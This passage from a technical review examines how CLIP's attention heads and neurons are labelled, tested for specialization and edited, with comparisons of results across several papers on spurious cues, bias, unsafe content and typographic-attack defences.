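The 2025 paper's table of examples presents L22H10 as an "Animals" head with a full score, but its complete list puts the head under "Colors" for the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 and omits it from the top heads of OpenAI's version. *ResiDual*, by Basile and colleagues, refers to "head 20 from layer 8" in a model with only 16 heads per layer. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a 2026 thesis that restates the study, corrects this to head 8 of layer 20. Anyone who wants to disable a head should first rerun the labelling on their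 own copy of the model, or they may test the wrong head.

### Consistency scores for six CLIP models

Avinash Madasu and colleagues scored the last four layers of the same six CLIP models twice. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), they ran TextSpan, had ChatGPT name most of the heads, and checked by hand whether each text fitted its head's name. The association score is the share of heads with at least three texts that fit.

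*Pruning the Paradox* replaced the manual check with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet, and counted a text only if all three models accepted it. The 2025 results give the share of heads at each score from 0 to 5, so adding the shares for 3, 4 and 5 gives the share of heads that meet the threshold used in 2024.

| Model and training data | At least 3 of 5 texts fit, 2024 | At least 3 of 5 texts fit, 2025 | All 5 texts fit, 2025 |
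|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The 2025 shares are much higher, even though requiring three judges to agree sounds stricter. Lenient judging is probably not the main reason, because one of the researchers rated 100 texts by hand and agreed well with the language models (Cohen's kappa was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). ChatGPT may instead have given the heads broader names the second time.

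Broad labels inflate some scores. L21H5 has a full score under the label "Descriptive", but almost any text in the pool would fit that label, and the head's 2023 texts describe an inquisitive facial expression, typographic patterns and a burst of motion, among other things. Of the 21 heads with full scores in the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, four have similarly broad labels ("Descriptive" twice, "Descriptions" and "Visual"). Not counting these four lowers the share of heads with full scores from 33% to 27%. The counting head, by contrast, does not have a full score, even though all five of its 2023 texts concern numbers.

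The 2024 paper concludes that larger models are easier to interpret. In support of this, ViT-L/14 has a larger share of heads with full scores than the smaller models from the same source. But when the threshold is three texts, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 does worse in the 2025 results than both of OpenAI's smaller models.

The 2024 paper also has an entanglement score, which measures how often heads share a label. A score of 0 means that every head has its own. The two large models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four smaller ones scored between 0.44 and 0.54. This score also depends on how ChatGPT words the labels, since two heads labeled "Descriptive" and "Descriptions" would count as having different roles.

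### How many directions a head's output uses

Basile and colleagues studied head outputs without labels in five large vision transformers: OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model, BLIP (another image-text model), DINOv2 and a standard ViT. For each head, they estimated the dimension of its output, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe how the output varies between pictures.

They estimated the dimension in two ways. The linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The nonlinear dimension comes from TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. The more dimensions the data have, the closer this ratio is to 1. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio's logarithm averages $1/d$, so an average of 0.05 would indicate 20 dimensions.

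The two estimates differ when the data lie on a curved surface. For example, points along a spiral drawn on paper need two principal components, but one number, the distance along the spiral, locates each point.

In the early layers, the linear and nonlinear estimates of a head's dimension are similar, and the first principal component explains about half of the head's variance. Toward the output, the linear estimate keeps rising, while the nonlinear estimate peaks around the middle of the network and then falls. The first component's share drops to about 10%. This pattern appears in all five models, including those trained without text, so matching images to captions does not cause it.

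A late head's output can depend on relatively few factors and still need many straight directions to describe it. A list of texts is a set of straight directions, so even a head with a simple role may need a long list. But depending on few factors does not show that a head has only one role. Colour has three factors (hue, saturation and brightness), so a head that tracks colour could depend on as many factors as a head that tracks three unrelated properties.

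MLP layers are harder to label with a single property than heads are. It takes 474 principal components to explain 99% of the variance of the last MLP in the OpenCLIP model, but at most 64 for any head in that model. The texts that describe the MLP in layer 20 mention a zoo, a motorsport race and a "nostalgic vibe".

### Whether one component carries the role

Basile and colleagues say that the first principal component captures a head's role "in some cases", such as the letters head, but they do not report how many.

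They publish scores for the second component of all 64 late heads. Each score measures how similar the component's five texts are to TextSpan's five, in standard deviations from the similarity between TextSpan's texts and the whole pool. Only seven heads score above 2, and 37 score below 1. The texture head L22H0 has the highest score, 3.73, followed by the counting head L23H10 with 2.90. The shape head L22H1 and L20H4, whose texts describe numbers of people, also score above 2.

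The second component is perpendicular to the first, so a high score suggests that a head's theme extends beyond a single direction. High-scoring heads are therefore better candidates for specialization than their text lists alone would suggest. The evidence is not conclusive, because the score ignores sign, so a list unusually different from TextSpan's would also score high.

A head's role can also depend on which token it writes to. The label "letters" for L22H8 comes from what the head adds to the class token. For what it adds to the patch tokens, Basile and colleagues found that the texts for the first component included a natural landscape, the Egyptian pyramids and italic text. Single letters appeared only among the texts for the second component. Of all the heads in the last four layers, L22H8 differed most between the class token and the patches.

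### Stability across image sets

Basile and colleagues describe the roles of specialized heads as "surprisingly stable" across 14 image sets. But their comparison shows that this holds for only a few late heads per image set, while early heads are stable on almost any pictures, so stability alone is poor evidence of specialization.

Random noise is a useful control. The counting head, L23H10, and L23H1 both kept their ImageNet directions on two sets of digits. But L23H1 also stood out on random noise, so its stability on digits is weak evidence that it specializes in numbers. The 2023 texts for L23H1 include a retro diner, an intense athlete and a futuristic bioreactor, and it is one of only three late heads in the model that scored 0 or 1 in 2025.

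A head can change on a new image set without its label being wrong. The colour head, for example, shifts on black-and-white sketches, where colour doesn't vary. A fair test uses new image sets in which the property still varies.

The study also reports an average correlation of 0.97 between the models' rankings of the image sets by overall resemblance to ImageNet. This correlation does not show that heads in different models have matching roles.

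### Three explanations for heads without a clear role

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three reasons why a head might have a mixed list. Each leads to a different prediction.

The head may have no coherent role. If so, rerunning TextSpan with new images and a different pool of texts should produce another mixed list that has little overlap with the first. People should also be unable to say what the images with the highest output along each main component have in common. L20H8 fits the first prediction, since only one of its five texts reappeared in a rerun on the same model.

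Alternatively, the text pool may lack the right description. In that case, people who see the pictures but not the texts should be able to name a shared property. The researcher can add that description to the pool and run TextSpan on new pictures. If this explanation is right, TextSpan should pick the new text first, and that text should explain clearly more variance than the old first choice. L21H12 would be a good head to try, because grainy film, macro photography and "vintage nostalgia" could all reflect a photographic style that no single sentence in the pool describes.

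Several heads may have a clear role only in combination. The embedding is a sum, so a researcher can add two heads' contributions for each picture and run TextSpan on the result. If the heads share a role, the resulting list of descriptions should be more coherent than either head's own list. The 64 late heads form 2,016 pairs, and some will look coherent by luck, so any promising pair needs a second test on new pictures.

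A head may also have several clear roles. This is easy to check with the directions that Gentile and colleagues found in the weights, because each direction gets its own list. A head with several roles should have coherent lists on different subjects, whereas few lists should be coherent if the head has no role.

### Concept heads in models that generate text

Basile and colleagues tested specialization more directly in *Head Pursuit* (October 2025). They used a method related to TextSpan to find the heads for a concept, reversed the sign of those heads' output, and compared each effect with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads.

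Some heads in the language model Mistral-7B have lists as clear as the best ones for CLIP heads. L25H14 gives December, July, April, October and February. L18H27 gives COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton.

To test whether such heads affect performance selectively, the researchers asked Mistral trivia questions. Reversing the eight heads most associated with country names, out of 1,024 in the model, clearly reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly as the researchers reversed more heads, and reversing random heads made no significant difference. When they instead picked heads by the average score each gave to country names, reversing them reduced performance on both kinds of question equally, so this simpler method found important heads but not specialized ones.

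The same approach worked with an incomplete word list. Reversing 32 heads associated with offensive words cut toxic responses to 66% of their usual number on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing random heads resulted in 113% and 95% of the usual number.

In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which answers questions about images, the method picked many of the same heads for two sets of digit images. Reversing these heads also made the model worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. This is good evidence for number heads, because the three image sets look very different. The same trends appeared in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All these heads are in the part of the model that generates text, so the results do not confirm the role of any head in CLIP's image encoder.

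The results for CLIP may not carry over to newer image encoders such as SigLIP. The consistency scores cover only OpenAI and OpenCLIP models, while the dimension study also covers BLIP, DINOv2 and a standard ViT. SigLIP combines its patch tokens in a separate attention layer instead of using a class token, so a researcher would have to adapt the decomposition before labelling SigLIP's heads.

### A checklist for calling a head specialized

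The evidence so far suggests four requirements:

1. Coherent labels. Nearly all of the head's top texts fit a label that would exclude most of the pool, and a rerun gives texts on the same theme.
2. Matching images. The pictures that score highest for those texts show the property. A version of this test needs no text: take one picture and find others for which the head's contribution is most similar. For one picture, Gandelsman and colleagues got black-and-white objects from a colour head and pairs of objects from a counting head. They judged the matches by eye. A stricter test would use people who don't know the label.
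3. Stability across data. The theme persists on new image sets in which the property varies, and the head does not behave the same way on random noise.
4. A selective effect when removed. Disabling the head harms tasks that need the property more than it harms other tasks, and more than disabling random heads from the same layer does.

None of these studies shows that any head in the ViT-L/14 catalogue meets all four criteria. L22H8 has the best labels, which got a full score, and a rerun returned the same five letters. L23H10 has matching images and kept its directions on two sets of digits. But the studies do not disable either head alone to test whether the model gets worse at recognising letters or counting. L21H11 belongs to a group of location heads that Gandelsman and colleagues disabled together, which made CLIP rely less on the background when classifying birds. This supports the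 group's label but does not show what L21H11 does by itself.

The strongest evidence that a single head specializes in one property is for L11H6 in OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/16. *Pruning the Paradox* gives it a full score under the label "Locations", and *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* shows that it retrieves pictures matching a location text. Disabling the model's location heads lowered its accuracy at identifying a photo's country, out of 211, from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. L11H6 is the model's only "Locations" head with a full score, so it probably accounts for the drop. Neither paper tests whether L11H6 keeps this role across image sets.

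## Editing and reusing CLIP by changing its heads

If a head's label is right, removing the head should take away the property the label names and leave most other abilities intact. Gandelsman and colleagues relied on this in 2023 when they removed location heads to make CLIP depend less on backgrounds. Later researchers changed smaller parts of heads, learned from data which parts to strengthen, or searched for harmful heads without labeling them.

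### Removing the heads for an unwanted cue

The basic edit has four steps:

1. Name the unwanted cue. This is a property that often accompanies the right answer but does not determine it, such as the scenery behind a bird.
2. Find the heads whose text lists describe that property.
3. Ablate those heads, and measure accuracy separately on pictures where the cue misleads the model.
4. Ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers, and compare.

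Suppose a picture shows a sparrow over a lake. The place heads favour "waterbird" over "landbird" by 0.03, and the rest of the embedding favours "landbird" by 0.02, so CLIP wrongly answers "waterbird". If the place heads favour neither class on average, mean ablation leaves "landbird" ahead by 0.02. The same edit can make a correct answer wrong. For a blurry duck on a lake, the rest of the embedding might favour "landbird" by 0.01, so CLIP would need the place heads' contribution to answer "waterbird".

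### The Waterbirds test

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds from CUB with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and both kinds appear against water and land backgrounds, which gives four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. For the unedited ViT-L/14, that group is landbirds on water backgrounds, where accuracy is 47.7%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

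Gandelsman and colleagues read each head's list of text descriptions, manually marked the heads whose lists were about geography or setting, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds over land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
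| Landbirds over water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds over land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All pictures | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group after random ablation | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

The random comparison used the best result from five trials, each of which removed ten random heads. In ViT-L/14, the best random removal raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, so part of the 25.2-point gain might have come from removing almost any heads. The remaining 15 points are good evidence for the labels, especially since taking the best of five favours the random heads.

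ViT-H/14 gained only 6.1 points, from 37.2% to 43.3%, but this does not necessarily mean that its labels failed. Before the edit, it recognised waterbirds 32.6 points more often over water than over land. The edit reduced this difference to 19.0 points and the difference between backgrounds for landbirds from 25.4 points to 10.1, so the model did rely less on the background. Its main problem is that it tends to call birds landbirds on any background. Removing place heads does not correct this, and it made the model recognise waterbirds over water less often.

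Researchers have since tried the same edit in DINO and DeiT, which were trained without text. They have also edited embeddings by expressing them as weighted lists of words and deleting some of the words.

### Weakening single directions inside a head

Removing a whole head also removes whatever else it contributes. SITH allows a finer edit because it can target single directions. Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each of the 4,096 word lists from the last four layers of ViT-L/14 related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the strength of every direction whose list scored 3 or more to zero.

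| Edit of ViT-L/14 | All Waterbirds pictures (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Place heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The finer edit beats removing whole heads by 2.6 points in the worst group. However, Gentile and colleagues set the heads to zero in this comparison. The 2023 edit replaced them with averages (mean ablation) and reached 72.9%. The results favour SITH when no images are available for computing averages, but they don't show that it beats mean ablation.

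The method can also strengthen useful directions. Gentile and colleagues described each class name in a task with related concepts, then scored each direction by how closely its words matched those concepts. They multiplied the direction's strength by

$$\alpha_i = \max(0.8,\; R_i + \tau)$$

where $R_i$ is the score and $\tau$ is a constant that shifts all the scores. A direction with $R_i + \tau = 1.1$ becomes 10% stronger, and no direction loses more than 20% of its strength. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft models and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random factors slightly lowered accuracy on all three. The gains are small, but they required no labelled images.

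The results for unsafe content are mixed. Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the directions against seven categories, including violence, sexual content and self-harm. They removed directions that scored 4 or 5 and reversed the effect of those that scored 3 by setting their strength to −1. They then searched a collection of matched safe and unsafe pictures and captions. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned the matching safe item in the top ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that other researchers further trained to avoid unsafe content.

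| Query | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP with SITH edit | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The edit helps a little with unsafe images and hardly at all with unsafe text. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model outperforms Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so does the unedited OpenCLIP model. Safe-CLIP is far better on unsafe queries. Finding directions with unsafe labels was therefore not enough to make the model avoid unsafe content.

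### Learning how much of each component to keep

Basile and colleagues used training data to choose which parts of CLIP to keep. In a first experiment with OpenCLIP's ViT-L, they kept only 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384, and removed everything else, including the MLPs. Keeping the heads that individually classified labelled pictures best raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 70% to 73%, while keeping random heads lowered it to 33%. Accuracy rose most on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 54% to 85%, but fell on textures from 63% to 59%. The embedding thus contains information about digits that other parts of the model obscure, but a small set of heads does not suit every task.

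Their method, ResiDual, adjusts the principal components within each head and MLP instead of keeping or dropping whole heads. For a contribution $x$ with average $\mu$, it computes

$$x' = \Phi^{-1}\,\text{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(x-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Phi$ expresses the contribution in terms of its principal components, $\text{diag}(\lambda)$ multiplies each component by its own learned scale, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the result back. If a head's contribution has the values 2 and 1 along its first two components, scales of 0.1 and 3 turn them into 0.2 and 3, so the second component now dominates. Training on labelled pictures from the new task changes only the scales. The components and averages, which come from ImageNet, stay fixed, and so do the text embeddings of the class names.

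ViT-L has 384 heads with 64 components each and 24 MLPs with 768 components each, so there are about 43,000 scales, one per component. Basile and colleagues compared ResiDual with a linear aligner, a learned 768 by 768 matrix applied to the final embedding.

| Change to OpenCLIP ViT-L | Learned numbers | Average accuracy, ten datasets (%) | House numbers, SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 41 |
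| One weight per head | 384 | 84 | 70 |
| One scale per component of the finished embedding | 768 | 84 | 64 |
| ResiDual, main components of heads only | 13,200 | 91 | 85 |
| ResiDual, all components | 43,000 | 92 | 86 |
| Linear aligner | 590,000 | 91 | 75 |

ResiDual matches the linear aligner on average with about a fourteenth of the learned parameters. Its largest advantage is on house numbers, probably because the final embedding mixes the digits with information that a linear map cannot separate from them. The linear aligner is better on some tasks, such as traffic signs (94% against 92%). Basile and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole image encoder as an upper bound, and both methods came close to its performance.

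These results are stronger evidence for the decomposition than for the heads' labels, because ResiDual never uses the labels. ResiDual can only rescale what the components already contain, so Basile and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks that need information CLIP never extracted.

### Searching for harmful heads without naming them

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) looks for heads to suppress without considering what they represent. Its method, the Attention Ablation Technique (AAT), divides a head's attention weights on image patches by ten, then rescales all the head's weights to sum to 1. Most of the attention then usually goes to the class token. Later layers run on the edited output, so the edit changes the head's indirect effects as well as its direct ones.

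Disabling heads one at a time in a Chinese-language CLIP model showed that the search was worthwhile. Suppressing the single most harmful head raised mean recall on a validation set from 79.9% to 81.1%, and suppressing every head that was harmful by itself raised it to 82.5%. To find better combinations, the researchers developed two searches that use 1,000 captioned pictures:

- A genetic algorithm represents each candidate edit as a list of heads to suppress. It combines and mutates the best lists, favouring those that make true image-caption pairs more similar than the most confusable false pairs.
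- A gradient-based search gives each head an adjustable weight and trains only those weights with CLIP's usual matching loss.

On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the genetic search raised mean recall for finding pictures from captions from 58.9% to 61.5% with ViT-B and from 66.8% to 68.7% with ViT-H. The largest gain in any test was 11.1 points, for the Chinese ViT-H finding captions from pictures. After the researchers added 500 ImageNet examples to the search data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points in all three model sizes.

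The genetic search suppressed between 31% and 40% of the heads in the English models, depending on model size. The losses appeared on pictures unlike the photographs in the search data. On three sets of images showing code, calculations or words to translate, the share of queries for which the right picture ranked first fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on average. On nine sets of natural pictures, it rose from 74.8% to 77.4%. Queries about text within natural pictures also improved, so the losses on code can't be explained simply by the search having suppressed the heads that read text.

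Ordinary fine-tuning of Chinese-CLIP on the same 1,000 examples did about as well as AAT or up to 2.2 points better on the dataset the examples came from. On a second dataset, it did worse than AAT at every model size, and sometimes worse than the unedited model.

AAT's success shows that researchers do not need to label heads to find ones whose removal improves a score. But a search can remove reliance on backgrounds only if its data include pictures with misleading backgrounds, because otherwise place heads look helpful. With reliable labels, a researcher can choose the place heads without such pictures and anticipate which other tasks removing them might damage.

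### Locating demographic bias

CLIP also links people's occupations with their gender. Yasser and colleagues studied this in 2026 with an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and 25,416 pictures of people in 42 occupations from the FACET benchmark. The unedited model classified 64.30% of the pictures correctly. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses. Predictions differed significantly by gender in 19 occupations and by age in 7.

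To find the heads responsible, they averaged each head's contribution over all pictures of an occupation. They compared this average with text embeddings for the occupation and for six demographic groups, such as "female" and "older", each built from five phrases. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, its average matched one group clearly better than the others and matched the occupation well enough.

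As a second check, they reran TextSpan with occupations and demographic groups added to its pool of descriptions. A demographic description among a head's first 20 would support the ranking, because TextSpan had about 3,500 others to choose from.

The ranking identified four heads in the last layers. Cramér's V, the measure of bias, is 0 if the model's predictions have the same distribution for every group and 1 if they depend as strongly as possible on the group. Mean-ablating the four heads lowered V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362, or about 5%, and raised accuracy by 0.42%. In the most stereotyped occupations, one head in the final layer accounted for most of the reduction, and the changed predictions shifted toward the correct occupation. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. For age, ablating the candidate heads had weaker and less consistent effects, so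 information about age may be spread over more of the network.

The comparison with random heads makes the result look more certain than it is. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and chose the one that minimised bias without lowering accuracy, using the same pictures as for the final result. They acknowledge this problem, but argue that the search chose thresholds rather than individual heads and that random heads provide an independent check. However, they did not run a similar search for the random heads. It would be fairer to choose the thresholds using some of the pictures and measure bias on the rest.

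Yasser and colleagues do not recommend the ablation as a way to remove bias. Disabling a head that pushes predictions toward one gender can leave the model biased toward another. Their statistical tests also exclude non-binary people, because FACET has only 55 pictures of them, and fewer than 20 for any one occupation.

### Suppressing heads that read text

CLIP can label a picture by a word written on it instead of by what the picture shows. For example, it labels a cat a goose when "Goose" is written over the cat. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use neither class labels nor a text pool to look for the heads responsible for such typographic attacks working.

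They first train a sparse transcoder, a network that rewrites each head's output as a few active features and predicts the attention block's output from them. Each head has its own encoder, so no feature combines the outputs of several heads. Two scores then identify the heads that read text:

- The Clarity Score is the average similarity between the embeddings of the pictures that activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because the pictures look alike. A feature for the words "Tamron" and "Tabor" scores low because they can appear on anything.
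- The normalized Text Attribution Score uses pictures to which the researchers have added text in a known place. It measures how strongly attention to the text patches supports the feature, compared with attention to the other patches. If the average support is 0.06 for text patches and 0.02 for the rest, the score is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75.

A low Clarity Score alone is ambiguous because a feature that responds to several unrelated things would also score low. The second score is more direct evidence of reading. Liu and colleagues average the scores over each head's features and select only the heads whose averages are extreme for their layer.

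Liu and colleagues shift attention in the selected heads from the patches to the class token, much as AAT does. Across five CLIP models and four typographic benchmarks, this raised accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered general classification accuracy by up to 1%. They report better results than earlier defences, including ones that require labelled data.

To reduce the cost on ordinary pictures, they also suppress a head only when its output is unusually large. If $\varphi_i$ is the length of the vector that head $i$ adds to the class token, the head is suppressed when

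$$\frac{\varphi_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that length on pictures without text, and $\theta$ is a threshold. This version kept the protection with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. But the test responds to unusual activity in a text-reading head, which a genuine shop sign could cause as easily as an attack. A defence of this kind would suit an object classifier better than a search engine for street signs.

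### Finding pictures that share one property

Heads can also be useful without any change to the model. Ordinary image search compares whole embeddings, which mix subject, colour, setting and everything else. Gandelsman and colleagues instead compare two pictures $I$ and $I'$ by the contributions of a single head:

$$\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\, c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle$$

For a photograph of two red apples, a colour head should find pictures of other red things, and a counting head should find pictures of other pairs of objects. Gandelsman and colleagues do not measure how often the results share the intended property. The similarity formula also does not divide by the vectors' lengths, so pictures that produce a large output from a head can rank high for many queries. Subtracting the head's average output and using cosine similarity would reduce this problem.

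Gentile and colleagues search with single directions, which can be narrower than a whole head. For example, one direction might find green things, while a whole head might find pictures with similar colours. In an AI model's ratings, the pictures they retrieved from CC12M matched the directions' words best for directions in the last layer. These ratings support the labels but do not measure whether people find the search results useful.

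### How edits go wrong

A cue that is unwanted in one task can be useful in another. Removing place heads helps with Waterbirds, but Madasu and colleagues found that disabling location heads made a smaller CLIP model worse at naming a photo's country. A researcher should therefore test an edited model on tasks that need the removed property and on every group in the original task. Average accuracy can hide a loss in one group. For ViT-H/14 on Waterbirds, average accuracy rose even though accuracy on waterbirds against water backgrounds fell by 7.5 points.

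Choosing heads by hand makes an edit harder to reproduce. The 2023 paper labels L22H2 "Locations", but its texts describe everyday scenes. Someone looking for backgrounds would probably remove this head, while someone looking for countries and regions would keep it. Having a language model rate the descriptions makes the procedure more consistent, but the researcher still has to choose what to ask it and what rating to use as the cutoff. Repeating the edit with several cutoffs would show how much the result depends on them.

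Tuning an edit on the test images exaggerates its benefit. In AAT's genetic search, the score on the search data kept rising during the last 30% of generations, while performance on separate test data levelled off. Without the separate data, the researchers could have mistaken that rise for further improvement. Revising a hand-made list of heads after seeing the worst-group accuracy can also exaggerate the benefit, so the list should be final before testing.

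## Describing single neurons through the attention heads that follow them

Attention heads are only a small part of CLIP's image encoder. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, for example, has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. In 2024 Gandelsman and colleagues developed a way to describe these neurons automatically by following each neuron's output through the attention heads in later layers.

### Why direct effects and deletion reveal little

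The direct effects of CLIP's MLPs are nearly the same for every image, so a neuron's direct effect does not show what the neuron responds to.

The indirect effect, an alternative measure, can be small even for a neuron that matters, because other neurons often encode the same concept and later components may compensate for the neuron's removal (self-repair).

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. For most layers, the total drop in the answer's score was smaller than the layer's direct effect alone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour in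 several other language models, but the repair was incomplete and noisy, and its strength varied between heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components were already counteracting the deleted one, rather than switching on after the damage as the word "repair" suggests. If a neuron raises a score by 10 and a later component always cancels 30% of that, their combined effect is 7. Deleting the neuron removes both effects, so the measured drop is 7, although the neuron itself contributed 10.

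To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened a signal in four language models. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded in proportion to the signal's strength, and 52 of those opposed it. A backup that switched on at a threshold would have produced a step instead of a straight line.

Compensation also occurs in vision models. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing all the blocks of one type together lowered accuracy 3.7 to 8.4 times as much as expected from the losses when blocks were removed one at a time.

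### Deriving the second-order effect

Gandelsman and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring what a neuron passes to the embedding through later heads in a single, unaltered run.

Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has an activation $p_i$ on each token $i$ and a fixed output vector $w$, so it adds $p_i w$ to that token. A later head multiplies each token by its attention weight $\alpha_i$ and its matrix $W_{VO}$. Since the token is a sum and $p_i w$ is one of its terms, the neuron's share of the head's contribution is $\alpha_i\, p_i\, P W_{VO}\, w$. Adding up these shares over all tokens and all later heads gives the second-order effect:

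$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h} \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\; p_i^{l,n}(I)\Big)}_{\text{depends on the image}}\; \underbrace{P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

The first factor is one number per head, which is high when the neuron is active on the patches the head attends to. The second factor is a vector in the joint space that gives the direction the embedding moves when that head passes on the neuron's output.

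For example, suppose a neuron has activations of 4 and 1 on two patches. Head A gives these patches attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The image-dependent numbers are 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1 for A and 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.0 for B. If the vectors, which are the same for every image, are (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B, the second-order effect is 2.1 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 0.8).

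Gandelsman and colleagues include CLIP's normalization steps in the second factor, so in practice it also varies slightly with the picture.

### Second-order effects in ViT-B/32

To find out which neurons matter, Gandelsman and colleagues took one layer at a time, replaced the second-order effects of all its neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, and measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 (of 12, counting from zero). In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

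The researchers concluded from tests that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. In one test, they kept a neuron's effect on the images where it was largest and, on all the others, replaced it with its average. Accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy fell significantly. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

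One direction per neuron is also nearly enough. A neuron in layer 9 has 24 later heads, so its effect is a weighted sum of 24 vectors and could point in many directions. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated it as

$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\, r_n^l + b_n^l$$

where $r_n^l$ is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, $b_n^l$ is its average effect, and $x_n^l(I)$ is the only part that changes with the picture. Replacing the effects of every neuron in a layer with this approximation lowered accuracy only negligibly.

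They compared second-order and indirect effects in layer 9:

| Effect, layer 9 of ViT-B/32 | Accuracy after averaging it (%) | Variance explained by the first component (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Second-order | 29.6 | 48.2 |

The intact model scores about 63%. Averaging the indirect effects lowers this by about 11 points, and averaging the second-order effects lowers it by about 33. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to self-repair. The earlier example shows why the two tests can differ. Altering the neuron inside the running network also removes the opposing −3, so the score falls by 7. Averaging its effect in the final sum leaves the −3 in place, so the score falls by 10. The second-order test therefore shows how much the neurons contribute to the embedding, but it overstates how much worse CLIP would perform without them.

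Some of the damage could also come from the size of the change rather than the information lost. Kousar and Zia checked for this by shuffling the entries of each perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its content. In MambaVision, shuffled and real ablations of single blocks did almost equal damage. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones. The comparison in layer 9 of CLIP has no such control.

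One direction per neuron is enough for ImageNet classification, but it does not describe everything the neuron contributes. In the table, the first component explains only 48.2% of the variance.

### Labelling a neuron's direction with text

Since $r_n^l$ is a vector in the joint space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it as a weighted sum of text embeddings. They chose the texts by orthogonal matching pursuit, a method related to TextSpan that refits all the weights each time it adds a text. The weights can be negative, and a minus sign before a text means that $r_n^l$ points away from it.

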